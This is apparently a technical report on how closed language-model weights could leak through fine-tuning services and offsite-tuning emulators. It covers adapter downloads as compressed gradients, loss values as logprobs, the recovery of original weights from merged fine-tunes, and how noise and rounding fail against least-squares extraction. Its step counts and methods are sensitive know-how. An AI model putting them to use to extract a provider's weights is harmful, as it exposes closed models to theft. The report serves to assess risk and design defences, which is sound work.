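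OpenAI is closing this service. According to its timetable, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers won't be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models.

Google also tunes closed models. *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* gives an example with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that Google hosts the result. Through Google Cloud's *Tuning API*, customers can set the number of passes over the training data, the learning-rate multiplier and the adapter size (presumably its rank). They can also supply validation examples, on which Google calculates metrics during training. For open models, *From research to production*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a different arrangement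 in which the customer chooses where to store the tuning job's output.

Customers have far more control with Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, a service for training open-weight models with 1 billion to more than 1 trillion parameters. They write the training loop and choose the examples for each step. Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, which customers can download. The company's *TrainingClient* documentation lists gradients among the results of each call, but its example code reads only the loss, and the company says the gradients accumulate on its side.

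Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a temporary exception on 5 November that let customers tune the new 594-billion-parameter model while its weights were still closed. The company planned to publish the weights a week later, after safety tests, so an attacker would have gained little by extracting them.

None of the three companies describes adapter downloads for a model it intends to keep closed. A developer might still offer such downloads to outside researchers, who may need to study the adapter itself.

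### How an adapter compresses a gradient

A LoRA adapter adds the matrix product *BA* to a frozen weight matrix *M*. If *M* has *d*_in inputs and *d*_out outputs, *A* is *r* × *d*_in and *B* is *d*_out × *r*, where *r* is the rank. The adapter therefore has *r*(*d*_in + *d*_out) numbers. Training usually starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, so the adapter initially leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

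Let *G* be the parameter gradient of *M*. The chain rule gives the gradients of the two small matrices:

gradient of *B* = *G A*ᵀ

gradient of *A* = *B*ᵀ *G*

Since *B* starts at zero, the gradient of *A* is also zero, and the first step changes only *B*. A plain gradient step subtracts the gradient times a learning rate *η*, which gives:

*B* = −*η G A*ᵀ

Software usually also multiplies *BA* by a fixed factor, which only changes the scale. The customer downloads both *A* and *B*, and can calculate *G A*ᵀ if they know the learning rate. Each of the *r* columns of *G A*ᵀ is a weighted sum of the columns of *G*, with the weights from a row of *A*.

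For example, the input (1, 2) and the error (1, −1) at the output gave a parameter gradient with the rows (1, 2) and (−1, −2). With a rank of 1, *A* = (3, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1, *G A*ᵀ is (5, −5) and *B* becomes (−0.5, 0.5). The customer learns that the two errors are equal and opposite, just as they would from the full gradient. But they learn much less about the input, because 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ is 5 for both (1, 2) and (0, 5).

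A job with one token and one step thus reveals the whole error vector at the output of each adapted matrix, up to scale, but only *r* mixtures of the input vector. This is not enough to solve for the matrix. In the example model's feed-forward block, the attacker needs each neuron's final value and two errors. A rank-16 adapter reveals both errors but compresses the 28,672 neuron values into 16 numbers.

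At rank 16, the adapter for an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 262,144 numbers, while the full gradient has 67 million. An adapter covering every matrix in the example model's 80 layers has 207 million numbers, or 0.3 per cent of the number of weights in those layers. After one step, 100 million of them are still the random starting values of *A* and reveal nothing about the model.

The other 107 million numbers, in *B*, depend on the model. By the equation count, an attacker needs at least 637 one-step adapters to cover the 68.45 billion weights in the layers. If each job uses only one token, the columns of *B* are all multiples of the same error vector, which leaves about 6.7 million independent numbers per adapter and raises the minimum to about 10,000 adapters.

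An attacker could recover the missing inputs by repeating a job on the same text. If the provider draws a new random *A* each time, each job gives 16 new mixtures of the same gradient's columns. After 512 jobs, the attacker would have 8,192 mixtures and could solve for the full gradient of any matrix with 8,192 inputs. The matrix that projects back to the hidden width has 28,672 inputs and would need 1,792 jobs. These numbers assume plain gradient steps and precise values. No published experiment appears to have tried this on a language model.

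### Long jobs, large batches and Adam

Ordinary fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps. From the second step on, *B* is no longer zero, so *A* starts to change too, and each new gradient comes from a slightly different model. While these changes are small, the final *B* is approximately:

*B* ≈ −*η*(*G*₁ + *G*₂ + … + *G*_T)*A*ᵀ

The customer receives only the sum and cannot tell how much each step contributed. Even this approximation fails in a longer or more aggressive job, and the attacker would have to simulate the whole training run without knowing the weights.

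Large batches have a similar effect, because the gradient for a batch is the average over its examples. A bigger batch mixes more unknown errors and inputs into each value in the adapter, while the number of values stays the same. An attacker can read the error vector directly from *B* when the batch has only one token. If it has more than 16, a rank-16 adapter contains only 16 mixtures of the error vectors, too few to determine even the space those vectors span.

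A customer who can download the adapter after every training step can isolate each update by subtracting one version from the next. Tinker's customers could do this because they decide when to save. OpenAI keeps the versions from the last three passes through the training data, but customers can only send prompts to them.

The choice of optimiser also affects how much an adapter reveals. Tinker and most other language-model training use Adam, which keeps a running average of each entry's gradient and another of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, plus a small constant *ε*. On the first step, after Adam's standard correction for starting both averages at zero, an entry with gradient *g* changes by:

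−*η g* / (|*g*| + *ε*)

If *ε* is tiny, the result is almost exactly −*η* or +*η*, whatever the size of the gradient. In the example above, *B* would be (−0.1, 0.1), and it would be the same if the gradients were 5 and −0.01 instead of 5 and −5. Each entry of *B* then contains only a sign, which is one bit of information instead of 16. For the example model, this raises the minimum number of adapters given by the bit count from 341 to about 10,500.

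This protection depends on who sets *ε*, which Tinker's customers can choose along with Adam's other settings. If *ε* is much larger than the gradients, Adam divides every entry by nearly the same number, so the step is again proportional to the gradient.

Adam's running averages would reveal more than the adapter's changes, because after one step the first average is a multiple of the gradient. Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* explains that a saved training state includes these averages so that customers can resume training. However, the download function accepts only a separate kind of file, made for using the weights outside Tinker.

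A fine-tuning service that lets customers download adapters can therefore resemble a service that returns gradients, if the customer controls enough of the job. If the customer trains on one short example for one step with a suitable optimiser, the adapter is a compressed gradient. A long job with large batches and fixed settings instead produces a mixture of gradients that nobody has shown how to separate.

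### Recovering the original weights from merged models

After training, developers often add *BA* to *M* and store only the sum, because the merged model runs as fast as the original. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that several merged fine-tunes of one model can reveal the original weights. The attacker has the merged matrices but not the separate *A* and *B*:

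*M*′ᵢ = *M* + *B*ᵢ*A*ᵢ

Each merged matrix is *M* plus a low-rank matrix, so the method searches for a single matrix whose difference from every merged matrix has low rank. It starts with the average of the merged matrices and then repeats two steps. First, it subtracts the current estimate from each merged matrix and uses singular value decomposition to find the *r* largest components of the difference. Second, it subtracts those components from each merged matrix and averages the results to get a better estimate.

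Suppose the original is a three-by-three diagonal matrix with entries (10, 10, 10), and three rank-1 fine-tunes change the diagonal to (16, 10, 10), (10, 16, 10) and (10, 10, 16). Their average, (12, 12, 12), is the first estimate of the original. Subtracting it from the first fine-tune leaves (4, −2, −2). Removing the largest component of this difference, 4, from the first fine-tune gives (12, 10, 10). After the same correction to the other two, the new average is 10.67 in each position. The next round gives 10.22, and the estimate keeps approaching 10. Two of these fine-tunes would not be enough, because the first two, for example, could equally be rank-1 changes to an original of (16, 16, 10).

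Horwitz and his co-authors tested the method on open models, where they could check the answer. Two of the tests used Mistral-7B, a language model. One set of fine-tunes taught it to follow instructions, and the other added further training on human preferences. The errors in the table are typical values per weight, converted from the averages in the paper.

| Model | Rank | Merged fine-tunes | Difference before the attack | Error after the attack |
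|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ViT) | 16 | 5 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32 | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, instructions | 64 | 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, preferences | 64 | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

The fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, came from a public website where users share adapters. Images from the recovered model were almost identical to those from the original. Recovering Mistral-7B took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. The attack required no training data and did not involve running the model.

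An attacker who doesn't know the adapters' ranks can infer them by subtracting the merged matrices from one another in pairs. Each subtraction cancels *M* and leaves a matrix whose rank is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks. Horwitz and colleagues used these sums to find the correct ranks in hundreds of combinations. Subtraction also identified a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that they had mixed in with fine-tunes of version 1.5, because its difference from the others had full rank.

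High ranks make recovery harder. With five fine-tunes of the image classifier, the method worked at rank 16 but failed at rank 32, where the error was about as large as the change from fine-tuning shown in the table. The errors for Mistral-7B are far smaller than the rounding error of 16-bit weights, so the merged weights in those tests apparently had higher precision. Rounding merged models to 16 bits for publication adds errors that do not have low rank, which would make recovery less exact.

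The attack does not work with adapters alone, because *BA* does not include *M* as a term the way a merged matrix does, and averaging any number of adapters will not produce it. Adapters depend on the original weights only through the gradients that trained them, so an attacker would have to solve the much harder equations described earlier. Most published attacks on fine-tuning have other aims. *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks on fine-tuning into those that extract the training data and those that manipulate the model's outputs.

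A provider that wants to keep a model closed can't release even one merged version, because that version would already be a working model with nearly all the original weights. Horwitz and colleagues consider a developer who publishes several safety-trained versions of a model but withholds the original, which might give dangerous instructions. In 2024, they knew of no model family released this way with LoRA. They also knew of no defence, and a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

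### A reported loss is a logprob

For language models, the training loss is normally the average negative logprob of the target tokens. If a training example has a one-token answer and the service reports a loss of 2.3, the model's logprob for that token is −2.3, or a probability of about 10 per cent. For longer answers, the customer multiplies the loss by the number of tokens to get the total negative logprob. If a two-token answer has a loss of 1.1 and adding a third token raises the loss to 1.5, the totals are 2.2 and 4.5, so the third token's logprob is −2.3.

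The customer writes the answers in the fine-tuning data, so they can measure any token, however unlikely. Reporting losses could therefore reopen the channel that Carlini and colleagues used, even if the provider has restricted the combined use of logprobs and logit bias.

How much the channel reveals depends on how many values the provider reports and how much it averages them. An attacker needs about 1.05 billion logprobs to recover the example model's output layer. A single validation loss for a whole file provides far too little information for this, and the example in OpenAI's guide has only three decimal places (0.134).

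Losses for each training step can also indicate the batch size. In *Fine Tune GPT-3.5 Results File*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer described a job with 12 examples and eight passes that produced 96 rows, one for each time the model trained on an example. Another job with 4,000 examples and three passes produced 1,500 rows instead of 12,000, which suggests that each row covered a batch of eight.

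Training losses are also less useful to an attacker because the model changes after every step. The output-layer attack compares many logits from the same hidden state, but updates to an adapter in earlier layers change that state. Only the loss from the first step comes from the original model, unless the attacker can set a learning rate so low that the model hardly changes.

Tinker removes these obstacles. It can calculate the loss without training, and it passes the logprobs of the target tokens to any loss function the customer writes. For a closed model, this would be close to an interface that returns full logits, although the customer would need a separate measurement for each token of interest.

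RAND's warning about custom loss functions concerned an engineer whose function could use any part of the model, including its weights. Tinker's custom loss functions receive only logprobs, so they can't read out an inner weight this way.

### Limits on jobs, batches and rank

A provider that wants to offer adapters for a closed model can restrict the jobs that produce them, for example by lowering the rank, which makes every adapter smaller. In late 2025, Google Cloud supported adapter sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8. If these are ranks, the example model's largest adapter would have 104 million numbers, half as many as at rank 16, and its smallest would have 13 million. But even a rank-1 adapter reveals the whole error vector from a job with one token and one plain gradient step, so a low rank works best with a minimum job size.

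OpenAI requires at least ten examples per job, but such a minimum does little if the customer can submit ten copies of the same example, because the average of ten identical gradients is the same gradient. The provider would have to require different examples, which would hardly inconvenience ordinary customers, since OpenAI recommends starting with 50 examples and Google recommends at least 100 to 500.

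Even when the examples within a job are all different, an attacker could run two jobs that differ in only one example. If both jobs take a single plain gradient step from the same starting *A*, subtracting one adapter from the other cancels the shared examples. Using a new random *A* for each job prevents this, but it gives an attacker new mixtures when they repeat a job. The provider can block both methods more reliably by requiring many steps and releasing only the final adapter.

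The provider also has to control the batch size and the optimiser. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference lists the batch size, the learning-rate multiplier and the number of passes as job settings, and the sample job in its guide uses a batch size of 1. These settings are much less risky at OpenAI than at a service that offers weight downloads, because OpenAI's customers never see the resulting weights.

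The output layer is a poor place for a downloadable adapter, because the errors at that layer reveal the token probabilities. A fine-tuning job with one token and one plain gradient step would give the customer all 128,256 probabilities up to a scale factor, which the reported loss would determine. Adapters in the inner layers also reveal the errors at those layers, but an attacker has no similarly simple way to interpret them.

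A cap on downloads would probably inconvenience legitimate customers least. Most need only a few adapters, while an attacker needs at least 637 from the example model, even if every number in *B* is useful. At ten downloads a year, an attacker with one account would need more than 60 years to collect them. With 100 accounts, it would take less than a year, so the provider would also need to look for related jobs across accounts.

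## Compressed emulators for fine-tuning without the full weights

Fine-tuning services require customers to upload their data, which a hospital may not be allowed to do, and the provider can't send the hospital the model without giving up the weights. *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) proposes that the provider instead send an emulator, a smaller and weaker stand-in for most of the model. The customer uses it to fine-tune on their own machines.

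### How offsite-tuning works

The provider divides the model into a small trainable part, usually the first two and last two layers, and a frozen part, the layers in between. The paper calls the trainable part an adapter, but unlike a LoRA adapter, it consists of whole layers of original weights. The provider compresses the frozen part into the emulator, then sends the emulator and the trainable layers to the customer. The customer trains those layers on their own data, keeping the emulator fixed, and returns only the trained layers. The provider puts them back around the original frozen layers to produce the plugged-in model.

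The emulator supplies gradients for the trainable weights. Suppose a model multiplies its input by three numbers in turn, *y* = *c* · *b* · *a* · *x*, where *a* and *c* are trainable and *b* is secret. If *b* = 4, *c* = 3 and *x* = 1, a small increase in *a* raises *y* by 12 times as much, because *c* · *b* · *x* = 12. An emulator that replaces *b* with 3 gives 9 instead. This gradient is too small but has the right sign, so training still moves *a* in the right direction. An emulator that replaces *b* with −1 gives −3, which would move *a* in the wrong direction.

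Xiao et al. set three conditions for success. The plugged-in model must do better on the customer's task than the untuned original. It must also do better than the fine-tuned emulator, or the customer would keep using the emulator. Finally, it should perform nearly as well as a model that the provider fine-tuned directly.

### Dropping layers, pruning and rounding

Compressing the frozen part by rounding its weights or by pruning (setting the smallest weights to zero) produced emulators that were almost as good as the plugged-in model, which breaks the second condition. Dropping whole layers worked better. A transformer tolerates this fairly well because each layer only adds its changes to the hidden state, so the state can skip a missing layer. The method always keeps the first and last frozen layers and spaces the other kept layers evenly between them.

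For the two smaller language models, they then used distillation, which trains the remaining layers to reproduce the hidden states that the full frozen part outputs. The table shows average accuracy on eight question-answering tests, calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | Layers sent | Untuned original | Fine-tuned emulator | Plugged-in model | Direct fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
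| GPT2-XL | 20 of 48, 16 of them distilled | 41.9% | 45.4% | 48.3% | 49.9% |
| OPT-1.3B | 12 of 24, 8 of them distilled | 42.5% | 46.6% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| OPT-6.7B | 22 of 32 | 48.4% | 35.6% | 53.0% | not run |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 16 of 30 | 46.0% | 42.0% | 52.1% | not run |

All four language models meet the first two conditions on average, and the two that can be compared with direct fine-tuning come close to it. However, GPT2-XL's emulator alone already did better on these tests than the untuned original. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the emulator scored 92.7 per cent and the plugged-in model 93.2, so a customer with a similar task would have little reason to return anything.

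The gap almost disappeared in two image classifiers with a billion weights each. Across six sets of photographs, their fine-tuned emulators were on average less than half a percentage point behind the plugged-in models. Xiao and colleagues expect a larger gap on harder image tasks.

Training a LoRA adapter on GPT2-XL's outer layers, instead of training all of those layers' weights, cut the number of trainable weights from 123 million to 410,000 with no loss of quality. It was 6.5 times as fast as fine-tuning the whole model and used less than a fifth of the memory. Using LoRA doesn't hide any more of the model's weights, because the customer still needs the layers underneath the adapter.

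### Choosing what to remove

Spacing the kept layers evenly treats every layer as equally useful. *ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses reinforcement learning to find out which layers matter. It gives every layer an importance score and builds trial models in which small substitute networks replace half the layers. If a trial model has a lower loss than the average of its batch, *ScaleOT* raises the scores of the layers that model kept. It trains the substitutes between trials.

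The finished emulator keeps the important layers and replaces the rest with the substitutes, which the paper calls harmonizers. ScaleOT then weakens the emulator by reducing the rank of its attention matrices, keeping only their largest components. Doing the same to the feed-forward blocks damaged the plugged-in model too much.

ScaleOT still has to train the substitutes. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, avoid this by calculating which parts of the frozen layers to remove. The ideal cut leaves the gradients that reach the trainable layers almost unchanged but makes the emulator's own answers much worse. Each possible cut therefore gets a score:

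score = change in the gradients − *λ* × increase in the loss

The method uses 1,500 example texts to estimate the first term from second derivatives of the loss and the second term from ordinary gradients. It then looks for the cuts with the lowest scores, removing components from the attention matrices and whole neurons from the feed-forward blocks. The number *λ* sets how important it is for the emulator to be weak relative to having accurate gradients.

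The next table uses the same eight tests. The original method's result for LLaMA-7B is without distillation, which was too demanding for the available hardware.

| Method | OPT-1.3B, emulator | OPT-1.3B, plugged in | LLaMA-7B, plugged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned original model | | 42.5% | 49.8% |
| Original offsite-tuning | 46.6% | 49.0% | 54.1% |
| ScaleOT without rank reduction | 47.1% | 50.3% | 61.2% |
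| ScaleOT | 46.2% | 49.9% | 58.2% |
| GradOT | 45.0% | 49.8% | 58.2% |

Directly fine-tuning OPT-1.3B gave 49.9 per cent, so both newer methods lose almost nothing on that model. On LLaMA-7B, GradOT matches ScaleOT without any training. The largest model in the GradOT tests had 13 billion weights, and the researchers lacked the resources to try one the size of the example model.

Part of ScaleOT's gain comes from sending more of the model. Its usual setting replaces a quarter of the layers, so a customer tuning GPT2-XL would receive 36 of the 48 layers, compared with 20 under the original method. According to the paper, the customer receives 1.27 billion of the 1.64 billion weights before rank reduction.

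### Training the emulator itself

*FedProxy* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea by letting customers train the whole compressed model instead of only its outer layers. The method measures how much each layer changes the direction of the hidden state, removes the layers that change it least, and sends the rest to customers. Several customers train this smaller model together, and the provider copies the trained layers over the matching layers of the original.

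They tested it on LLaMA2-7B with half the layers removed, and averaged the results over four question-answering tests and four language-understanding tests from the GLUE collection.

| LLaMA2-7B | Question answering | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned original | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Original offsite-tuning, plugged in | 47.0% | 55.4% |
| FedProxy, half-size model alone | 42.6% | 86.0% |
| FedProxy, plugged in | 59.4% | 80.4% |
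| Direct fine-tuning | 65.9% | 88.6% |

The original method gained only a point or less here, whereas Xiao and colleagues found near-parity on smaller models and other tasks. FedProxy closed most of the gap. But on GLUE the half-size model did better alone than when plugged in, so customers would have been better off keeping it. Fan and colleagues say that their method reduces direct exposure of the original model but offers no formal guarantee.

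*LLEOT* (Zhong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent misuse of the emulator by raising its loss landscape (its loss as a function of its weights). The paper reports that the plugged-in model still adapts well.

### Better gradients need a closer copy

All these methods face a conflict between returning accurate gradients and hiding the weights. In the three-number model, an emulator gives the exact gradient for *a* only if it contains the secret number 4. In a transformer, the gradient for the first layers passes through the whole frozen part, so it depends on how that part's output responds to small changes in its input. An emulator that returned the right gradient for every input and every loss would have to respond to those changes exactly as the original does, which would make it a functional copy, apart from a possible constant offset.

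Useful fine-tuning needs much less than that, only roughly the right direction on one customer's data. The methods depend on this difference, which distillation shows can be small. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Emulator | Plugged-in model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL without distillation | 30.5 | 19.7 | 10.8 |
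| GPT2-XL with distillation | 17.6 | 14.9 | 2.7 |
| OPT-1.3B without distillation | 18.4 | 14.6 | 3.8 |
| OPT-1.3B with distillation | 15.5 | 13.2 | 2.4 |

Distillation improved both plugged-in models, but it improved the emulators more, so the gap between emulator and plugged-in model narrowed. Xiao and colleagues conclude from the remaining gap that the model's privacy is still well preserved, although distillation closed three-quarters of the gap for GPT2-XL. Without distillation, GPT2-XL's plugged-in model was hardly better than the untuned original, which had a perplexity of 20.4.

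### How much of the example model the customer receives

An emulator made by dropping layers consists of weights from the original model, and so do the trainable layers. The customer also needs the embedding and output layers to turn text into vectors and calculate a loss.

In the example model, the first two and last two layers are trainable, which leaves 76 frozen layers. If the emulator keeps half of these, the customer receives 42 layers of 856 million weights each, or 35.9 billion weights. The embedding and the output layer add 2.1 billion, so the customer gets 38.0 billion weights, 54 per cent of the model, without an attack. By comparison, RAND suggested that a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might be dangerous in a thief's hands.

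The table gives the same calculation for other emulators, assuming ScaleOT's usual settings and GradOT's settings for 7-billion-parameter models carry over. It counts only weights the customer receives unchanged.

| Emulator for the example model | Unchanged weights, in billions | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the frozen layers | 5.5 | 8% |
| A third of the frozen layers | 26.9 | 38% |
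| Half of the frozen layers | 38.0 | 54% |
| ScaleOT | 45.0 | 64% |
| GradOT | 48.4 | 69% |

ScaleOT and GradOT would also send low-rank versions of most attention matrices. GradOT's share is the highest because it keeps 80 per cent of the neurons in every frozen layer, and removing a neuron leaves the weights of the others unchanged.

Distillation lowers these shares because it changes the weights in the emulator's layers. After distilling half the frozen layers, only the 5.5 billion weights in the first row would be exact. The other weights would still have started from the originals, and none of these papers reports how far distillation moves them. An emulator built only from substitutes would also limit the exact weights to 8 per cent, but the substitutes would have to imitate 76 layers well enough to give useful gradients.

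A customer who obtains two emulators of different sizes may learn more than from either one alone. If the frozen layers are numbered from 0 to 75, the spacing rule published by Xiao and colleagues gives an emulator with 38 frozen layers the even-numbered ones up to 72, plus number 75. It gives an emulator with 26 every third layer, from 0 to 75. The smaller emulator therefore contains 12 layers that the larger one lacks. Without distillation, the two together would reveal 48.3 billion weights, or 68 per cent of the model. ScaleOT always replaces the least important layers first, so if the trainable layers stay the same, its smaller emulators contain no original layers that the larger ones lack.

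### Why a weak emulator does not mean secret weights

The papers on offsite-tuning measure the model's privacy by how far the emulator's performance falls below the plugged-in model's. This gap shows whether the customer can get the same performance from the emulator alone, but it is weak evidence of how many weights the customer has or how hard the others would be to reconstruct.

By the papers' measure, OPT-6.7B is the best protected of the four language models, even though the customer had 22 of its 32 layers, the largest share for any of the four, and distillation had not altered them. Its fine-tuned emulator scored 35.6 per cent, below both the plugged-in model, at 53.0 per cent, and the untuned original.

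In a more extreme case, a provider could send all 80 layers of the example model after multiplying the weights of one layer by −10. The emulator would probably produce nonsense, so the gap would be very large. But the customer would still have 98.8 per cent of the weights unchanged, and could find the damaged layer by looking for unusually large weights.

The measure is also based on a cooperative customer who trains only the outer layers, on one small task. An attacker could train every layer on far more data. Training can restore much of a compressed model's performance, at least on particular tasks. It raised the average of Fan and colleagues' half-size model over all eight tests from 37.3 to 64.3 per cent, well above the untuned original's 50.5 per cent. Brown and colleagues also repaired heavily compressed weights by retraining, but their compressed files kept some information about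 every matrix, whereas dropping a layer removes all the information in it.

Xiao and colleagues write in their description of the method that it does not compromise the model's ownership. At the end of the paper, however, they say they have not fully shown that no information leaks, and they leave open whether someone could reconstruct the full model from the emulator and the trainable layers. Later papers improved the emulators but kept the same measure. Du and colleagues repeat in their survey that the emulator conceals the complete model structure.

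### Filling the gaps with queries

Nobody appears to have published an attack that combines an emulator with ordinary queries to the full model. The customer would be well placed to try one, since they need access to the plugged-in model to benefit from the tuning.

The emulator contains the output layer in the developer's own coordinates, which Carlini and colleagues could not recover from logits. An attacker who has the full logits for an answer could therefore solve for the final hidden state.

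With half the frozen layers missing, 32.5 billion weights remain unknown. By the equation count, an attacker with full logits would need at least 4.0 million tokens, compared with 8.5 million for one who starts with none of the weights. With text alone, the bit count puts the minimum at 31 billion tokens instead of 66 billion. These savings are modest, and the attacker would still have to solve for 38 unknown layers at once.

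The emulator would probably be more useful to an attacker as a starting point for training. The attacker could put a new layer in each gap, perhaps a copy of a neighbouring layer, and train the new layers until the whole model gave the target's answers. Yao and colleagues describe an existing offsite-tuning method, CRaSh, that fills gaps in the emulator by repeating the layers it keeps. The known layers on either side of a gap work with hidden states in the original coordinates, so the new layer would have to learn to use those coordinates too. It might then compute something close to what the missing layer computes, but this would still be functional copying.

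The closest experiment concerns small models on phones and similar devices, where developers sometimes keep part of the model in protected hardware and leave the rest readable by the device's owner. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested five versions of this arrangement, in which the hardware hid the last layer, the first four layers, a random fifth of the layers, the largest 1 per cent of the weights, or all the ReLU steps. The attacker built a copy from the exposed part and a public model, then trained it on the target's answers, using fewer than one query for every 100 training examples.

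These copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made by an attacker who saw only the target's answers. Copies made with every weight were 4.24 times as accurate, so hiding part of the model removed only a small part of the advantage an attacker gets from having all the weights.

This result probably overstates the danger for the example model. The hardware hid much less than the 46 per cent that the emulator leaves out, and the targets were fine-tuned versions of public models, so the attacker could start from a good guess at the hidden weights. A closed language model may have no public relative that close. Zhang and colleagues also used public models to design a defence, in which the exposed part consists entirely of public weights and the developer trains only the hidden parts on private data. An emulator can't easily work this way, because it has to fit between layers of the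 secret model.

A dishonest customer could also tamper with the layers they return. Setting the last matrix of a layer's attention part and of its feed-forward block to zero makes the layer pass the hidden state on unchanged. If the customer did this to the last two layers, they could use full logits to calculate the hidden state that leaves the original frozen layers, except for its length. They could also design the first two layers to feed chosen vectors into the frozen layers. Together, these changes would give them roughly the same access as a customer in split learning, but with half of the server's layers already known.

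Which layers stay secret may matter as much as how many. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that developers should let customers run closed models on their own infrastructure, provided that the design prevents theft. In tests of one such design, attackers who had everything except the top layer used queries to train a working replacement for it. Hiding the same number of layers at the bottom gave much better protection. Offsite-tuning normally shares the bottom layers, because training them along with the top layers works much better than training the top alone. ScaleOT's importance scores also ranked the first layer highly in both models whose scores the paper plots.

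## Noise, rounding, query limits and narrower answers as defences

The attacks on logits, activations and gradients all solve equations built from the values the interface returns, so a provider can try to protect the weights by making those values slightly wrong. It can add a random number to each value or round the values more coarsely. An attacker can usually overcome both defences by collecting more answers than exact values would require.

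### How surplus answers cancel noise

Suppose a neuron multiplies its only input by a weight of 3, and the interface adds random noise with a typical size of 0.5 to each output. An attacker who sends an input of 1 a hundred times might read 3.4, 2.7, 3.1 and so on. Averaging the readings partly cancels the random errors. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so with 100 readings it is 0.05.

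Least squares does the same for a whole matrix. If the matrix has *d* inputs, the attacker needs *d* tokens just to determine the weights, and only the surplus tokens reduce the noise. When the inputs have a typical size of 1 and vary equally in every direction, the typical error in a weight is:

error = *σ* / √(*N* − *d* − 1)

Here *σ* is the size of the noise and *N* is the number of tokens.

If a typical weight is 0.02, a matrix with 8,192 inputs in the example model has outputs with a typical size of 1.8 (0.02 × √8,192). If the interface adds noise a tenth as large, 0.18, an attacker who accepts an error of 0.002, a tenth of a typical weight, needs (0.18 / 0.002)² = 8,100 surplus tokens. That makes about 16,300 tokens in total, only twice the minimum. Rounding the weights to four bits also causes an error of about 0.002, and RAND assumes that four bits are enough for a thief. Reducing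 the error to 1 per cent of a typical weight would take 810,000 surplus tokens, which still fit into seven prompts of the maximum length.

Rounding has much the same effect as small noise. If the interface rounds to the nearest multiple of Δ, the typical error is Δ/√12, or 0.29Δ, and it varies almost randomly from token to token as long as the values vary by much more than Δ. To match noise of 0.18, the provider would have to round to the nearest 0.6, which would leave fewer than 20 distinct values in common use. Ordinary 16-bit numbers near 2 have steps of about 0.016, so their rounding error is small enough that half a dozen surplus tokens would reduce the error in the weights to 0.002.

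The formula assumes that only the outputs are noisy. If the interface also adds noise to the vectors that enter the matrix, least squares slightly shrinks the estimated weights, and collecting more tokens does not fix this. With noise a tenth the size of the signal, the estimates are about 1 per cent too small, and the error is larger in directions where the inputs hardly vary. An attacker who knows the size of the noise can subtract its contribution from *X X*ᵀ and remove most of the error.

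A provider can also calculate the noise from the input, so that the same prompt always returns the same noisy answer. An attacker then can't average out the noise by repeating a prompt. But least squares works without repeats, because different tokens still get unrelated noise and their errors cancel as before.

### Experiments with noisy answers

Carlini and colleagues tested noise of this fixed kind against the output-layer attack. They added it to the logits they had collected from GPT-2, ada and babbage, extracted the layers again and measured the error in the recovered weights. They expected more noise to make extraction harder and the model less useful, but they didn't measure usefulness, so the experiment doesn't show whether a provider could add enough noise to stop the attack and still have a useful product.

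They also rounded the weights of LLaMA 7B to 8 and 4 bits. The attack found the same width with the same number of queries. This is expected, because a rounded output layer still computes every logit from the same 4,096 entries of the hidden state.

Khilar varied the noise on a toy model of width 64 whose logits had a typical size of 1. The table shows the drop in singular values that reveals the width, and the error in the recovered output layer, ignoring the unknown rotation.

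| Noise added to each logit | Width found | Size of the drop | Error per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 64 | 24,800-fold | 0.000003 |
| 0.01 | 64 | 248-fold | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 64 | 25-fold | 0.003 |
| 1 | 64 | 2.6-fold | 0.036 |

The attack found the correct width even when the noise was as large as the logits. The error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise. Because that error shrinks with the square root of the number of surplus answers, ten times as much noise would require roughly a hundred times as many surplus answers for the same accuracy. A real model's singular values fall off less neatly than a toy model's, so less noise could be enough to hide its width.

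Noise does more damage to the curvature attack on a feed-forward block, because the attack divides small differences by the square of the step between queries. For *f*(*x*) = *x*² at *x* = 3, steps of 0.1 gave the correct curvature of 2. If the interface rounds its answers to one decimal place, the same steps give an estimate of (9.6 − 18 + 8.4) / 0.01 = 0. With steps of 1, the rounded answers are 16, 9 and 4, and the estimate is correct at (16 − 18 + 4) / 1 = 2.

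Hasan and Vassilev tested rounding and noise on one of their small vision transformers with GELU. They either rounded the block's outputs to four decimal places or added noise with a typical size of 0.0001, then repeated the attack with larger steps.

| Step | Alignment with rounding | Share above 0.90 | Alignment with noise | Share above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0% | 0.33 | 0% |
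| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0% | 0.33 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 31% | 0.40 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0.91 | 86% | 0.75 | 41% |
| 0.30 | 0.92 | 87% | 0.91 | 88% |

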